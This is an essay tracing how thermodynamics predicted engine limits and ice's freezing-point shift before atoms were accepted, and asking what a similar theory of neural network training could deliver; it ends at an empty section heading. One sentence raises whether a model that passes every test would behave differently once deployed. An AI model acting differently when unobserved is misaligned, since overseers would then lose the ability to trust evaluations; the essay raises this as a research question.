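# Thermodynamics and statistical mechanics as models for understanding neural networks

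## Levels of description and what can be measured in a neural network

Thermodynamics describes matter through bulk quantities such as temperature, pressure and volume, and the laws connecting them. Statistical mechanics explains those laws through the behaviour of the many particles that make up matter. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models and image generators, also consist of very many simple parts, and physicists have used the methods of statistical mechanics to study them since the 1980s. Some researchers now hope for a similar general theory of networks, with laws about a few aggregate quantities that would hold whether or not anyone knew what each part was doing. Thermodynamics is an encouraging precedent because it predicted the performance of engines decades before physicists agreed that atoms existed.

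### One gas, two descriptions

A litre of air in a sealed container can be described at two levels. Its microstate is the position and momentum of every molecule. Each molecule needs three numbers for position and three for momentum, so a gas of n molecules needs 6n numbers, and a litre of air at room temperature holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. The macrostate is the gas's volume, temperature and pressure. Anyone with a thermometer and a pressure gauge can record the macrostate, but nobody has ever written down the microstate of a litre of air.

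In the framework that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) traces to Ludwig Boltzmann, a system's microstate determines its macrostate, so the pressure of a gas cannot change unless the position or momentum of some molecule changes. But swapping two identical molecules changes the microstate and leaves the macrostate the same. A vast number of microstates therefore share each macrostate. Boltzmann's entropy is S = k log W, where W is the number of microstates that share the macrostate and k is a constant.

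The macroscopic description is useful because it needs so few numbers. A state variable is an aggregate quantity, such as temperature, that helps determine how the whole system behaves. For a given amount of gas at equilibrium, meaning that its bulk properties have stopped changing, any two of volume, temperature and pressure determine the third. The equation of state is the formula that relates them. For a dilute gas of N molecules it is pV = NkT, where p is pressure, V is volume, T is temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At constant temperature, halving the volume doubles the pressure, an example of Boyle's law.

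Deriving the ideal gas law takes little knowledge of molecules. In the lecture *The structure of scientific reasoning and the nature of the physical world*, A. M. Steane assumes only that the gas has a large, constant number of parts, that they move independently, that they are interchangeable, and that one could in principle count their possible states of motion. Because the molecules move independently, doubling the volume gives each one twice as many places to be. For N molecules, the number of possible states W therefore grows as V to the power N, and the entropy, k log W, contains the term Nk log V. In thermodynamics, p/T equals the rate at which entropy rises with volume at constant energy. That rate is Nk/V, so pV = NkT.

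The argument for the equation of state does not depend on whether the parts are particles bouncing off the walls or quantum waves filling the container. Steane writes that "it does not matter" which they are. But the heat needed to warm the same gas by one degree does depend on how the energy of the parts relates to their momentum, and on whether the molecules can rotate. Deriving that quantity requires knowing these facts about the molecules, although measuring it does not.

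Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description, such as a microstate, with one that has fewer variables, such as a macrostate, by averaging or discarding detail. Boltzmann laid a grid over the possible positions and momenta of a single molecule and counted the molecules in each cell. He could ignore which molecule was which because the bulk properties of the gas depend only on the counts.

Only some ways of discarding detail work. Boltzmann's method succeeds only if the grid lines run parallel to the position and momentum axes, and physicists cannot eliminate the grid by shrinking its cells to zero size. Philosophers and physicists have offered several justifications for the grid, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rates none of them as entirely satisfactory. The argument also assumes that the molecules do not interact, so it is a good approximation for a dilute gas but a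 bad one for a liquid or a solid. Even in this textbook case, somebody had to find the right coarse variables, and the method relied heavily on the parts being independent.

When its parts do interact, a large system can change suddenly. As steam cools at atmospheric pressure, its density rises slowly until it condenses at 100 °C and the density jumps by a factor of about 1,600. This is a phase transition, an abrupt change in a system's overall state as a control quantity, here the temperature, varies smoothly. An order parameter is a macroscopic quantity whose value shows which phase the system is in. For steam and water, it is the density. For iron, it is the magnetisation, which is zero above about 770 °C because the atoms' tiny magnets point in random directions and cancel out. Below that temperature, the magnetisation rises from zero as they line up. The control quantity need not be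 a temperature. If one adds links at random between the points of a large grid, a connected cluster that spans the grid appears suddenly once the probability of a link passes a threshold. Researchers use "phase transition" in this looser sense when they describe the training of a neural network.

### Weights, loss, features and circuits

A neural network is a function f(x; θ). The input x might be an image or a passage of text, and θ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how the function maps inputs to outputs. Large language models have billions of weights or more. The network computes its output in a series of layers, each of which multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear operation. The intermediate numbers it computes for a given input are called activations. After training, the weights stay fixed,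 while the activations change with the input.

Training sets the weights. Whoever trains the network supplies a dataset and a loss, which is a number L(θ) that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the data. The weights start at random values, and a procedure called gradient descent then changes them in small steps:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here t is the step number, and the gradient ∇L lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Subtracting it moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. It is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose before training starts, like the number of layers.

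Gradient descent can be worked through by hand for a network with a single weight w, where f(x) = wx. The only training example requires an output of 2 for an input of 1, and the loss is (w − 2)². If w starts at 0, the loss is 4 and the gradient is −4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves w to 0.4 and the loss falls to 2.56. The second step moves w to 0.72 and the loss falls to about 1.64. Real training updates all the weights at once, usually using a new sample of the data at each step.

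None of this explains how a trained network arrives at an answer. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain this by finding the network's features, circuits and algorithms. A layer with a thousand units has a thousand activations, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in that space. The further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the property is present. *Interpretability through two lenses*, an August 2025 essay, gives ducks and words ending in "-ing" as examples of features. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

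These definitions are looser than the definition of loss. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. Its researchers work on the assumption that activations encode the variables of a computation, that successive layers combine those variables in circuits, and that the circuits together form an algorithm people can at least partly understand.

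### Complete access, and why it is not enough

Physicists of the nineteenth century could measure the macrostate of a gas and had to guess at the microstate. With neural networks the position is reversed. As Simon and colleagues stress, researchers can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value, and they know the rule that produces each step of training because they wrote it. The author of *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a commentary on their paper, puts it more strongly and holds that the fundamental laws of deep learning are already in hand. Ziming Liu (2026), in *What's the difference*, adds that a network is a closed system whose smallest parts and outer boundary we know, so a small-scale explanation of any large-scale phenomenon must exist in principle. He concedes that it may not be a useful one. (All of this applies to people who hold the weights. An outsider who can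 only send prompts to a company's model sees its outputs and little else.)

Simon and colleagues describe the obstacle as "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". They mean that the dynamics of training are nonlinear, coupled and high-dimensional, that they depend in subtle ways on the hyperparameters, and that no one has yet found a simple description of the data. Size alone cannot explain the difficulty, since a litre of air has far more parts than any network. Air is easy to describe because its molecules are alike and almost independent of one another. Weights are not alike, and how the loss responds to a change in one depends on the values of the others, so the reasoning that explains why Boyle's law holds whatever the molecules are does not carry over to networks without further argument.

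Some of the vocabulary used for gases also applies to neural networks. The full list of weights corresponds to the microstate. If two units in the same layer trade places, each keeping its incoming and outgoing weights, the list changes but the network computes exactly the same function, much as exchanging two molecules leaves the pressure of a gas unchanged. The loss is a macroscopic quantity because the weights determine it and many settings of the weights share any given value. Whether it is also a good state variable is an empirical question, which depends on whether the loss and a handful of other aggregates could be used to predict what the network will do next.

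Liu names two difficulties that remain even when everything in a network is visible. The first is choosing the levels of description and the quantities to observe at each. Neurons and weights are clear enough, but it is much less clear what should count as a circuit or a module. The second is connecting the levels to one another, and Liu says he has no idea yet how to do this beyond running more experiments.

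### Physics, biology and psychology

A level of description is a choice of which quantities to track in a system. Simon and colleagues suggest that people can study a model as physics, biology or psychology. The physics is what they call learning mechanics, a proposed mathematical theory that describes training in aggregate quantities. The biology is mechanistic interpretability, which studies features and circuits. The psychology covers the model's capabilities, personality and goals. *Quick paper review*, a response to their paper, identifies this level with behavioural evaluations, in which testers give a model tasks and score what it does. In this scheme, the biology sits between the physics and the psychology and connects them.

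These three levels differ both in how much detail a description discards and in whether its quantities mean anything to a person, so they can't be ordered on a single scale with physics closest to the parts. Simon and colleagues call learning mechanics too low-level to answer questions about meaning, although the quantities it tracks are coarse statistics, while *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021) observes that analogies with physics tend to make people zoom out. Both remarks are right, because the first concerns meaning and the second concerns detail. The loss is coarse, since it averages over all the data and depends on every weight, but it reveals nothing about a concept such as ducks. A duck feature is a fine-grained object inside one layer and has a plain meaning. The share of dangerous requests that a model refuses is both coarse and meaningful. A macroscopic law, in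 the sense of a stable relation between aggregate quantities that does not mention individual parts, could in principle concern either the loss or the refusal rate, but evidence for a law about one is not evidence for a law about the other.

Simon and colleagues liken their scheme to an older one by the neuroscientist David Marr. In *Vision* (1982), Marr argued that one must understand any information-processing device at three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register. The computational theory covers what the device computes and why. A cash register adds, and addition is the right operation because buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the total, and a refund should cancel a purchase. The level of representation and algorithm covers how it adds, for instance by using Arabic numerals and working from the right, carrying when a sum exceeds nine.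 The hardware level covers the physical parts that do the adding, which may be transistors or a child's brain. Marr thought the levels were only loosely related, so a phenomenon may need explaining at just one or two of them. The physical machinery of the eye mainly explains the afterimage one sees after staring at a light bulb. An explanation of the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two three-dimensional interpretations, must at least mention those interpretations.

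Marr used a gas in a bottle as his model for levels of description. He noted that nobody describes temperature and pressure by writing an equation for each particle. Instead, one describes them at their own level and tries to show that this description is consistent in principle with the one for particles. Earlier, Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had remarked that thermodynamics came first in the study of matter and that accounts of mechanisms usually come later. That paper has four levels instead of three, which is a reason not to treat the number as fixed.

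Marr's levels match physics, biology and psychology only roughly, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge. Marr's hardware level concerns what a device runs on, while the physics of training concerns how the network came to be as it is, which has no counterpart in Marr's example of a cash register. Behavioural tests record what a model does, but a computational theory must also explain why that is the appropriate thing to compute. Other researchers apply the levels differently. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply methods from cognitive science at each of Marr's levels. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025), the study of models through prompting and mechanistic interpretability converge at the algorithmic level, whereas *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) places interpretability research at all three. Marr's more lasting lesson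 is that an explanation has to be at the same level as what it explains.

### Typical inputs and every input

Theories modelled on physics favour accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds, and Simon and colleagues count this among the characteristics of learning mechanics. An average-case claim concerns inputs drawn at random from some distribution, for example that the expected loss will be below 0.1. A worst-case claim covers every input in a stated set. If a model gives a dangerous reply to one prompt in a million, it is true that it does so less than once in 100,000 prompts, but false that it never does so. At 100 million prompts a day, the model would give about a hundred dangerous replies daily.

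It must also be clear what a worst-case claim covers, such as all data distributions or all inputs. Many guarantees in classical learning theory hold for every possible data distribution but limit only the average error within each one, so they do not rule out a disastrous answer on a single input.

The laws of thermodynamics describe averages, but for a gas they behave as if they had no exceptions. Mechanics allows all the molecules in a litre of air to gather in the left half of the container, but the chance of finding them there is one in 2 to the power of 2.5 × 10²², so engineers ignore it. The laws are this reliable because a gas has a huge number of nearly independent molecules and because nobody chooses its microstate. Someone does choose the input to a neural network, and may be searching for one that makes it fail, so a law about the network's average behaviour may not hold for that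 input.

We can predict a gas's pressure from its volume and temperature without knowing anything about molecules, but we need to know about them to derive its heat capacity. Developers of AI systems want to predict the loss of a model ten times larger than the last one, choose a learning rate that will not ruin an expensive training run, find out whether a model that passes every test would behave differently once people rely on it, and remove one dangerous ability while leaving the others intact. As with the gas, we can ask which of these goals require an account of the network's features and circuits.

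## What thermodynamics predicted before atoms were accepted, and what it could not

Physicists worked out most of thermodynamics between 1824 and 1865, while they disagreed about what heat was and many chemists and physicists doubted that atoms existed. They nevertheless found a limit on the efficiency of every possible heat engine and predicted that pressure lowers the melting point of ice, which nobody had noticed. They still had to measure many other things, including how much pressure a boiler could take before it burst.

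### Gas laws and the steam engine

Robert Boyle published his gas law in 1662. In 1802 Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac reported that every gas he tried expanded by the same fraction of its volume for each degree of warming. His contemporaries put the fraction at 1/267 of the volume at 0 °C, and the modern figure is 1/273. Both men were summarising measurements. Boyle also suggested that the particles of air might be like tiny coiled springs, and his law held even though that suggestion was wrong.

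Engineers were meanwhile improving the steam engine by trial and error. Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, complained in 1824 that people understood very little of its theory and that attempts to improve it still depended almost on chance. He asked whether there was a limit to the work a given quantity of heat could produce, and whether air or alcohol vapour might do better than steam. He wanted a theory of heat engines as general as the mechanics that already covered every possible machine driven by falling water or by muscle.

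A steam engine takes heat from a furnace, turns some of it into work, and gives up the rest to the cold water in its condenser. Carnot mistakenly believed that all the heat reached the condenser, because he took heat to be caloric, a fluid that could pass from one body to another but could not be created or destroyed. He thought the engine did work because the caloric fell from a high temperature to a low one, much as water does work by falling through a mill wheel.

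### Why no engine can beat a reversible one

Carnot imagined air in a cylinder with a piston, a hot body and a cold body. The air expands while it touches the hot body and absorbs heat from it. It then expands further with no heat entering, which cools it to the temperature of the cold body. Next, the piston compresses the air while the air touches the cold body and gives up heat to it. Finally, the piston compresses the air with no heat leaving, which warms it to its starting temperature. The hot air pushes harder as it expands than the cold air resists as it is compressed, so each cycle produces a surplus of work. The cycle could also run backwards, using the same amount of work to carry the heat back to the hot body, because the air never touches a body at an appreciably different temperature.

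Suppose the hot body is at 450 K and the cold one at 300 K. A reversible engine that takes in 900 kJ does 300 kJ of work and gives 600 kJ to the cold body. Run backwards, it uses 300 kJ of work to draw 600 kJ from the cold body and deliver 900 kJ to the hot one.

Suppose an inventor claims to have a better engine, which gets 360 kJ of work from 900 kJ of heat and gives up only 540 kJ to the cold body. If 300 kJ of that work drives the reversible engine backwards, the hot body loses 900 kJ and gets 900 kJ back, while the cold body loses 600 kJ and receives 540 kJ. Overall, 60 kJ of heat from the cold body has turned into 60 kJ of work, and nothing else has changed.

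A ship that powered itself by cooling the sea would not violate the conservation of energy, but William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, took it as an axiom that no such engine is possible. His wording, quoted in *Statistical mechanics and thermodynamics* (Myrvold, 2011), rules out getting mechanical work from matter by cooling it below the temperature of the coldest surrounding objects. Rudolf Clausius's axiom was that heat cannot pass from a colder body to a warmer one without some other change. Suppose a reversible engine needs 900 kJ of heat to do 300 kJ of work. An engine that did the same work between the same two bodies on only 750 kJ would violate Clausius's axiom, because it could drive the reversible engine backwards and move 150 kJ from the cold body to the hot one with no other effect.

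Carnot himself believed that all the heat reached the cold body, so he would have concluded that the two engines together produced 60 kJ of work from nothing, which he rejected as perpetual motion. His conclusion still held after his theory of heat was abandoned, but it needed a new axiom. Thomson at first thought that an engine's power came from the transmission of heat, with none of it converted into work. He later set out how Carnot's conclusions had to be modified under the dynamical theory, in which heat is a form of motion.

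By this argument, all reversible engines working between the same two temperatures are equally efficient, so we need to calculate the efficiency of only one. For a dilute gas, the heat absorbed in a constant-temperature expansion is proportional to the absolute temperature. The engine above therefore gives up 300/450, or two thirds, of the heat it takes in and turns the rest into work. In general, the greatest possible efficiency is 1 − T₂/T₁, where T₁ and T₂ are the absolute temperatures of the hot and cold bodies. Carnot did not have this formula, and he admitted that he did not know whether a fall from 100 to 50 degrees yielded more or less work than a fall from 50 to zero.

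Clausius, who coined the word "entropy" in 1865, gave a quicker way to get the same number. When heat Q leaves a body at temperature T, the body's entropy falls by Q/T. The hot body therefore loses 900/450 = 2 kJ/K of entropy. Total entropy cannot fall, so the cold body must gain at least as much, which at 300 K takes 600 kJ of heat. At most 300 kJ is left for work. The calculation does not involve pressures, valves, pistons or molecules, and it applies equally to an engine that runs on steam, mercury vapour or a metal bar that lengthens and shortens.

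Real engines fall well short of this limit. But engineers could use the theory to find the losses, since any flow of heat between bodies at different temperatures that does no work is a waste. They could also see from it that hotter steam would raise the limit.

### A prediction about ice

In January 1849 the engineer James Thomson presented an untested prediction that water under pressure freezes at a lower temperature. His brother William had pointed out to him that, by Carnot's reasoning, water at 0 °C could be turned into ice at 0 °C with no net work. James at first thought this impossible, because water expands as it freezes, so the new ice could push a piston and do work without any having been supplied. In *Theoretical Considerations on the Effect of Pressure in Lowering the Freezing Point*, he concluded that the contradiction could be avoided only if pressure lowered the freezing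 point.

He calculated how much lower by imagining an engine that used ice instead of steam. The same derivation, in modern notation, is for one kilogram of ice.

1. At temperature T and ordinary pressure, the ice melts, absorbs latent heat L and shrinks.
2. The operator raises the pressure by a small amount dp, which lowers the freezing point by a small amount dT.
3. The water freezes at this lower temperature and expands against the higher pressure.
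4. The operator removes the extra pressure.

The engine's net work is the change in volume multiplied by dp. By Carnot's argument, it must also equal L multiplied by the efficiency, which is dT/T. Setting the two equal gives

dT/dp = TΔv/L

where Δv is the volume of the water minus the volume of the ice. A kilogram of ice takes up about 1.091 litres and a kilogram of water 1.000, so Δv is about −0.091 litres. With T = 273 K and L = 334 kJ, the freezing point changes by −7.4 × 10⁻⁸ K for each pascal of pressure, or about −0.0075 K for each atmosphere.

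James Thomson calculated 0.0075 °C too. He knew how much water expands on freezing and how much heat melts a cubic foot of ice. He took the work that a unit of heat yields in falling through one degree near the freezing point from Victor Regnault's measurements on steam. He could use steam data for ice only because Carnot's result holds for any working substance. In a footnote he acknowledged that he was assuming, as nearly everyone then did, that heat is conserved. This mistake hardly affected his answer, because an engine working across a difference of 0.0075 °C turns only about 1 part in 36,000 of the heat into work, so it gives up almost as much heat as it absorbs.

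James Thomson did not try to measure the effect, and thought its smallness explained why nobody had seen it. His brother William did the experiment a year later. *The Effect of Pressure in Lowering the Freezing-Point of Water experimentally demonstrated* describes his thermometer, which was filled with ether and sealed inside a glass tube so that the pressure could not squeeze the bulb. It covered about three degrees Fahrenheit, in divisions of about a seventieth of a degree. He put it in a strong glass vessel of ice and water and forced down a piston to raise the pressure.

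| Pressure added | Predicted fall | Observed fall |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1 atmospheres | 0.109 °F | 0.106 °F |
| 16.8 atmospheres | 0.227 °F | 0.232 °F |

He told Michael Faraday in a letter of 10 January 1850 that the agreement had very much surprised him. His pressure gauge and calibration were rough, and he attributed the close match partly to chance. That is a fair judgement of the third digit, but it does not weaken the evidence that the effect exists, has the predicted sign and is about the predicted size. He added that any liquid that contracts on freezing should freeze at a higher temperature under pressure.

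Josiah Willard Gibbs applied this reasoning to chemistry in the 1870s. His phase rule states that F = C − P + 2, where C is the number of independent chemical components, P is the number of phases present (such as solid, liquid and vapour) and F is the number of variables, such as temperature and pressure, that an experimenter can choose freely. For ice and water together, C is 1 and P is 2, so F is 1. Choosing the pressure settles the temperature, as it did in Thomson's glass vessel. For ice, water and vapour together, P is 3 and F is 0, so they coexist only at 0.01 °C and about 0.006 atmospheres.

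### The arrival of atoms

Clausius, James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann were by then explaining heat as the motion of molecules. Their theory implied that the second law of thermodynamics, which forbids the inventor's engine, was not strictly true. In an 1870 letter quoted by Myrvold, Maxwell compared the law to the statement that nobody who throws a tumblerful of water into the sea can get the same tumblerful out again. Gibbs wrote in 1875 that an uncompensated fall in entropy seemed to be improbable rather than impossible. Maxwell went further and held that small groups of molecules violate the law continually.

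Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading chemist, and Ernst Mach, a physicist and philosopher, still regarded atoms as at best a convenient fiction. Evidence from the small irregularities that thermodynamics leaves out later persuaded Ostwald. In 1905 Albert Einstein calculated how far a microscopic grain in water should wander as molecules strike it unevenly from different sides. The grain's typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of time, at a rate that depends on the number of molecules in a given mass of water. Jean Perrin and his students in Paris began measuring this motion in 1908.

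Perrin also counted grains of gamboge, a yellow resin, at different heights in a suspension. The grains should thin out with height as the atmosphere does, but far faster because they are much heavier than molecules. At four levels, each 30 micrometres above the last, he found grains in the proportions 100, 47, 23 and 12. From the rate of thinning he calculated the number of molecules in a mole, the chemist's standard quantity, as about 7 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³. Unrelated methods, such as calculations from radioactivity and from the blue of the sky, gave similar figures. Ostwald accepted atoms in 1909, 85 years after Carnot's argument.

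### What had to come from measurement

The equation pV = NkT cannot be deduced from the laws of thermodynamics alone. Those laws imply that an equation of state exists and that it must be consistent with other measurable quantities, but its form differs from one substance to another and has to be measured. Thermodynamics can then be used to derive new relations from it. Carnot inferred from the gas laws that, at equal pressure and volume, the heat capacity at constant pressure exceeds the heat capacity at constant volume by the same amount for every gas. Using data from the speed of sound, he estimated the difference for air as 0.300 of its heat capacity at constant pressure; the modern figure is about 0.286. He still needed other people's experiments to get the heat capacities themselves.

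Early molecular theory also failed to predict the heat capacities of gases correctly. In 1860 Maxwell calculated that for molecules that can rotate as well as move, the ratio of the heat capacity at constant pressure to that at constant volume should be about 1.33. The measured ratio for air was about 1.4. Physicists explained the difference only in the twentieth century, with quantum theory. Engineers who used thermodynamics avoided the problem by using the measured value.

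Thermodynamics also does not predict rates. A reversible engine reaches the limit of 1 − T₂/T₁ only by running infinitely slowly, so it delivers no power, and the theory does not specify how much efficiency is lost at a given speed. Chemists met the same difficulty when they tried to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. They could calculate from thermodynamics that high pressure and low temperature favour ammonia, but the gases hardly react at low temperatures. The German company BASF found a practical catalyst around 1910 by testing thousands of samples.

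The classical laws also do not let us calculate fluctuations. If a small region of gas contains N molecules on average, statistical mechanics predicts that the number typically varies by about √N. That is about 10 molecules, or a tenth of the total, in a region with 100, but less than one part in a hundred billion in a litre of air. An engineer can therefore ignore fluctuations without knowing why, but calculating how small a system must be before they matter requires a theory of its parts.

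### Principles, parts and the means available

In an article for *The Times* of London in November 1919, Einstein distinguished constructive theories from principle theories. Constructive theories, which he said include most theories in physics, build up complicated phenomena from simple hypothetical parts, as the kinetic theory explains pressure and heat flow by the motion of molecules. Principle theories start from general facts of experience and work out conditions that every process must meet. His example was thermodynamics, which starts from the fact that every attempt to build a perpetual motion machine has failed. Einstein credited principle theories with logical perfection and secure foundations, but he held that when people claim to understand a group of natural processes, they always mean that they have found a constructive theory.

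Steane disputes that last point in *The structure of scientific reasoning and the nature of the physical world*. He argues that the behaviour of the parts neither replaces nor explains the larger principles, and only gives examples of how a principle can take physical form. Even if every arch were made of stone, he says, stones would not explain arches. His argument is persuasive for Boyle's law but less so for heat capacities, which depend on the molecules, just as the load an arch can bear depends on the stone.

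Thermodynamics can also be read as a theory of intervention. Wallace (2014), in *Thermodynamics as Control Theory*, points out that the subject is misnamed. Newton's laws describe how a system changes when left to itself, but a thermodynamic system at equilibrium changes only when someone heats it, squeezes it or removes a partition. The laws of thermodynamics limit what such actions can achieve. A control theory in Wallace's sense specifies the system, the operations allowed on it, and the measurements that may guide the choice of the next operation.

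Wallace considers a simple case in which an operator can change external settings, such as the volume, and wait, but cannot make measurements. Assuming the results of statistical mechanics, he shows that the operator can take the system from one equilibrium state to another if and only if its entropy does not fall. Changing the settings slowly keeps the entropy nearly constant, because the unwanted increase is at most inversely proportional to the time taken.

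The ban on measurements matters because of a thought experiment by Maxwell. He imagined a being that could see individual molecules and guard a small hole between two vessels of air at the same temperature. By letting only fast molecules through one way and only slow ones the other, it would heat one vessel and cool the other without doing work. Maxwell wrote that the being could do what is "at present impossible to us", and he took this to mean that the second law holds for people who can only handle molecules in bulk.

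Myrvold develops this into the claim that heat, work and entropy are relative to the means available to an agent. When one body does work on another, many molecules move together in a way we can follow and use. When it heats the other, the motions are too small and irregular for us to track. In his example, Bob believes that two compartments contain the same gas, so he removes the partition and sees no change. Alice knows that the gases differ and has membranes that let one through but not the other. With these she can make each gas push a piston as it expands into the whole space, drawing heat from the surroundings. With one mole of gas in each of two equal compartments at 300 K, she gets about 3.5 kJ of work. To Bob, who counts the first and last states as the same, she seems to have broken the second law. Alice counts them as different states, with an entropy difference of 2R ln 2, where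 R is the gas constant. Myrvold rejects the word "subjective" because Alice and Bob differ in what their equipment can do, not in their opinions.

*Is thermodynamics subjective?* (2023) disputes this reading. It concedes that the reading was compelling in Maxwell's day, but argues against it from later developments in quantum statistical mechanics. Myrvold also argues that a science defined by possible manipulations cannot be fundamental physics. *Is thermodynamics fundamental?* (2022) replies that he never defines "fundamental" and assumes that a theory about manipulation can't qualify. The control reading suits an engineered system whether or not Myrvold is right about this. Laws about neural networks would likewise describe what developers can do with a particular set of controls, such as the learning rate, the data and the size of the model. Someone with finer controls, such as the ability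 to edit individual weights, might not be bound by them.

Philosophers also dispute whether thermodynamics reduces to statistical mechanics, that is, whether its laws follow from the behaviour of the parts. Myrvold (2024), in *On the Relation of the Laws of Thermodynamics to Statistical Mechanics*, shows that one can derive close analogues of the laws, which predict what will probably happen rather than what must happen. For large systems, the probability is so close to certainty that the difference has no practical effect. For small ones, repeated measurements of temperature give a spread of values, and the thermodynamic quantity is no longer well defined. He concludes that whether this is a reduction depends on how one defines reduction. For anyone hoping to copy the method, the more useful result is that a theory of the parts showed where the laws of the whole would fail.

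### Exploding boilers

In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) treats the steam engine as a precedent for AI safety. He compares today's AI developers to the engineers of the early 1800s, who improved their machines by tinkering and ran them at higher pressures than anyone understood. After a steamboat boiler exploded at Norwich in 1817, Parliament set up a committee. According to Hoogland, it recommended wrought iron, safety valves, pressure tests and long-term research into the gas laws. Thermodynamics, kinetic theory and a theory of sudden change followed, and gave engineers an idea of when mechanical systems would rupture. Hoogland compares the committee to the UK AI Security Institute, safety valves to the guardrails on AI systems, and pressure tests to evaluations for dangerous capabilities. He expects that evaluations will not be enough and that theory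 will again be necessary.

Sources confirm much of the beginning of this story. The boat blew up on Good Friday just after it had set off for Yarmouth. *The "Norwich Explosion" of 1817* calls the event tragic and momentous for 22 people. Hoogland reports ten deaths, while Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, quotes a member named Harvey as saying eleven. The House of Commons appointed a committee as a result. In the debate of 8 May 1817, Harvey blamed a boiler made of cast iron mixed with other metals. Two other members blamed an overloaded safety valve, meaning one held shut by too much weight to open in time. By July Harvey was blaming both the boiler's construction and the obstinacy of a person who had insisted on loading the valve.

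The committee relied on people who knew boilers. *Abstract of Evidence before a Select Committee of the House of Commons* begins with Bryan Donkin, an engineer who had volunteered to go to Norwich to find the cause of the explosion. Partington's *An historical and descriptive account of the steam engine* reprints the evidence of another witness, who priced a safety valve at about £4 and had refused to buy the Norwich boat because it had a high-pressure engine. The committee recommended wrought-iron boilers, inspection and testing, and two safety valves, each loaded to a third of the test pressure. According to Hansard, the committee was set up to find ways of preventing explosions on steamboats, and neither the debate that created it nor Harvey's summary in July contains any request for research into gases.

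Thermodynamics cannot have influenced any of this, because Carnot published seven years later. Parliament was also slow to act on what the engineers already knew. Harvey introduced a bill requiring certified wrought-iron boilers on 7 July. The next day the House put off further consideration for three months, by which time the session had ended. *On The Prevention Of Accidents From Explosion* records another committee in 1831, and the House of Commons' *Report on Steam Vessel-Accidents* followed in 1839.

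Boiler explosions were worse in the United States. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes how the steamboat *Aetna* blew up in New York Harbor in 1824, killing more than a third of the 34 people aboard. Members of Congress discussed banning high-pressure engines on steamboats, but they had almost no information about engines and boilers, and the resolution died. By 1838 explosions had killed over two thousand Americans, according to *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports*. Congress passed a steamboat law that year after considering a government-funded investigation by the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, which included tests of the strength of boiler iron and copper at different temperatures. Congress passed a stricter law in 1852, under which government inspectors tested boilers under pressure and licensed engineers and pilots. Britain set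 up official inquiries into boiler explosions in 1882. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first boiler code in 1915, ten years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people.

The central calculation in such codes comes from mechanics. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is pr/t, where p is the pressure above that of the air outside, r the radius and t the thickness of the plate. With a pressure of about 10 atmospheres, a radius of 60 cm and a plate 1 cm thick, the stress is about 60 megapascals. Tests that pull samples apart show that good wrought iron breaks at roughly 300 megapascals, so this boiler has a safety factor of five.

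Thermodynamics, together with measured tables, let engineers relate the temperature of steam to its pressure and work out why boilers burst so violently. Water at 180 °C stays liquid at 10 atmospheres, but if the boiler splits, about 15% of the water turns to steam almost at once, and steam takes up some 1,600 times as much room as water. The theory also gave engineers a reason to risk higher pressures. With a condenser at 40 °C, raising the steam from 100 °C to 180 °C raises the greatest possible efficiency from 16% to 31%, but it also raises the pressure tenfold.

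None of this predicts when a particular boiler will fail. One witness in 1817, the engineer Timothy Bramah, had already seen part of the problem. He warned that a boiler built for 100 pounds of pressure and tested at 200 might later burst at 40, because the test itself had injured it. In 1921 A. A. Griffith, a British engineer, explained how small flaws could have such large effects. He had been trying to understand why glass is so much weaker than the forces between its molecules would suggest. When a crack grows, it releases elastic energy from the stressed material around it, but creating the new surfaces costs energy. A crack spreads by itself once the energy released exceeds the cost, which happens at a stress of

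σ = √(2Eγ/πa)

where E is the stiffness of the material, γ is the energy needed to create a unit area of surface and a is half the length of the crack. For ordinary glass, a crack with a half-length of 1 micrometre gives a breaking stress of about 210 megapascals, and one a hundred times longer gives about 21. Metals deform around the tip of a crack, which absorbs far more energy, so engineers later replaced γ with a measured toughness.

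Griffith's argument resembles Carnot's. He compared energies before and after a crack grows, and did not need to describe how individual bonds break. But his formula requires the length of the worst crack, which measurements of temperature, pressure and average strength do not reveal. Investigators attributed the Brockton explosion to a crack hidden in an overlapping joint.

Hoogland's parallel holds for the sequence of accident, inquiry and practical rules, but the theory that followed was mostly about performance. Engineers could use thermodynamics to calculate how much work they could get from hotter steam, which makes it closer to the laws that relate a language model's loss to its size than to a theory of when the model will do harm. Hoogland's remark that performance has been easier to forecast than the point at which a system will break describes boilers well. Griffith's explanation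 of rupture came about a century after Norwich, later than the "two decades" or fifty years that Hoogland allows for the theory, and by then inspectors, valves and pressure tests had been in use for generations. This history supports paying for research into failure, as the American government did in the 1830s, but gives less support to the hope that a general theory of learning, such as the singular learning theory Hoogland later proposes, will produce a theory of failure along the way.

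## The proposal for a physics of neural network learning

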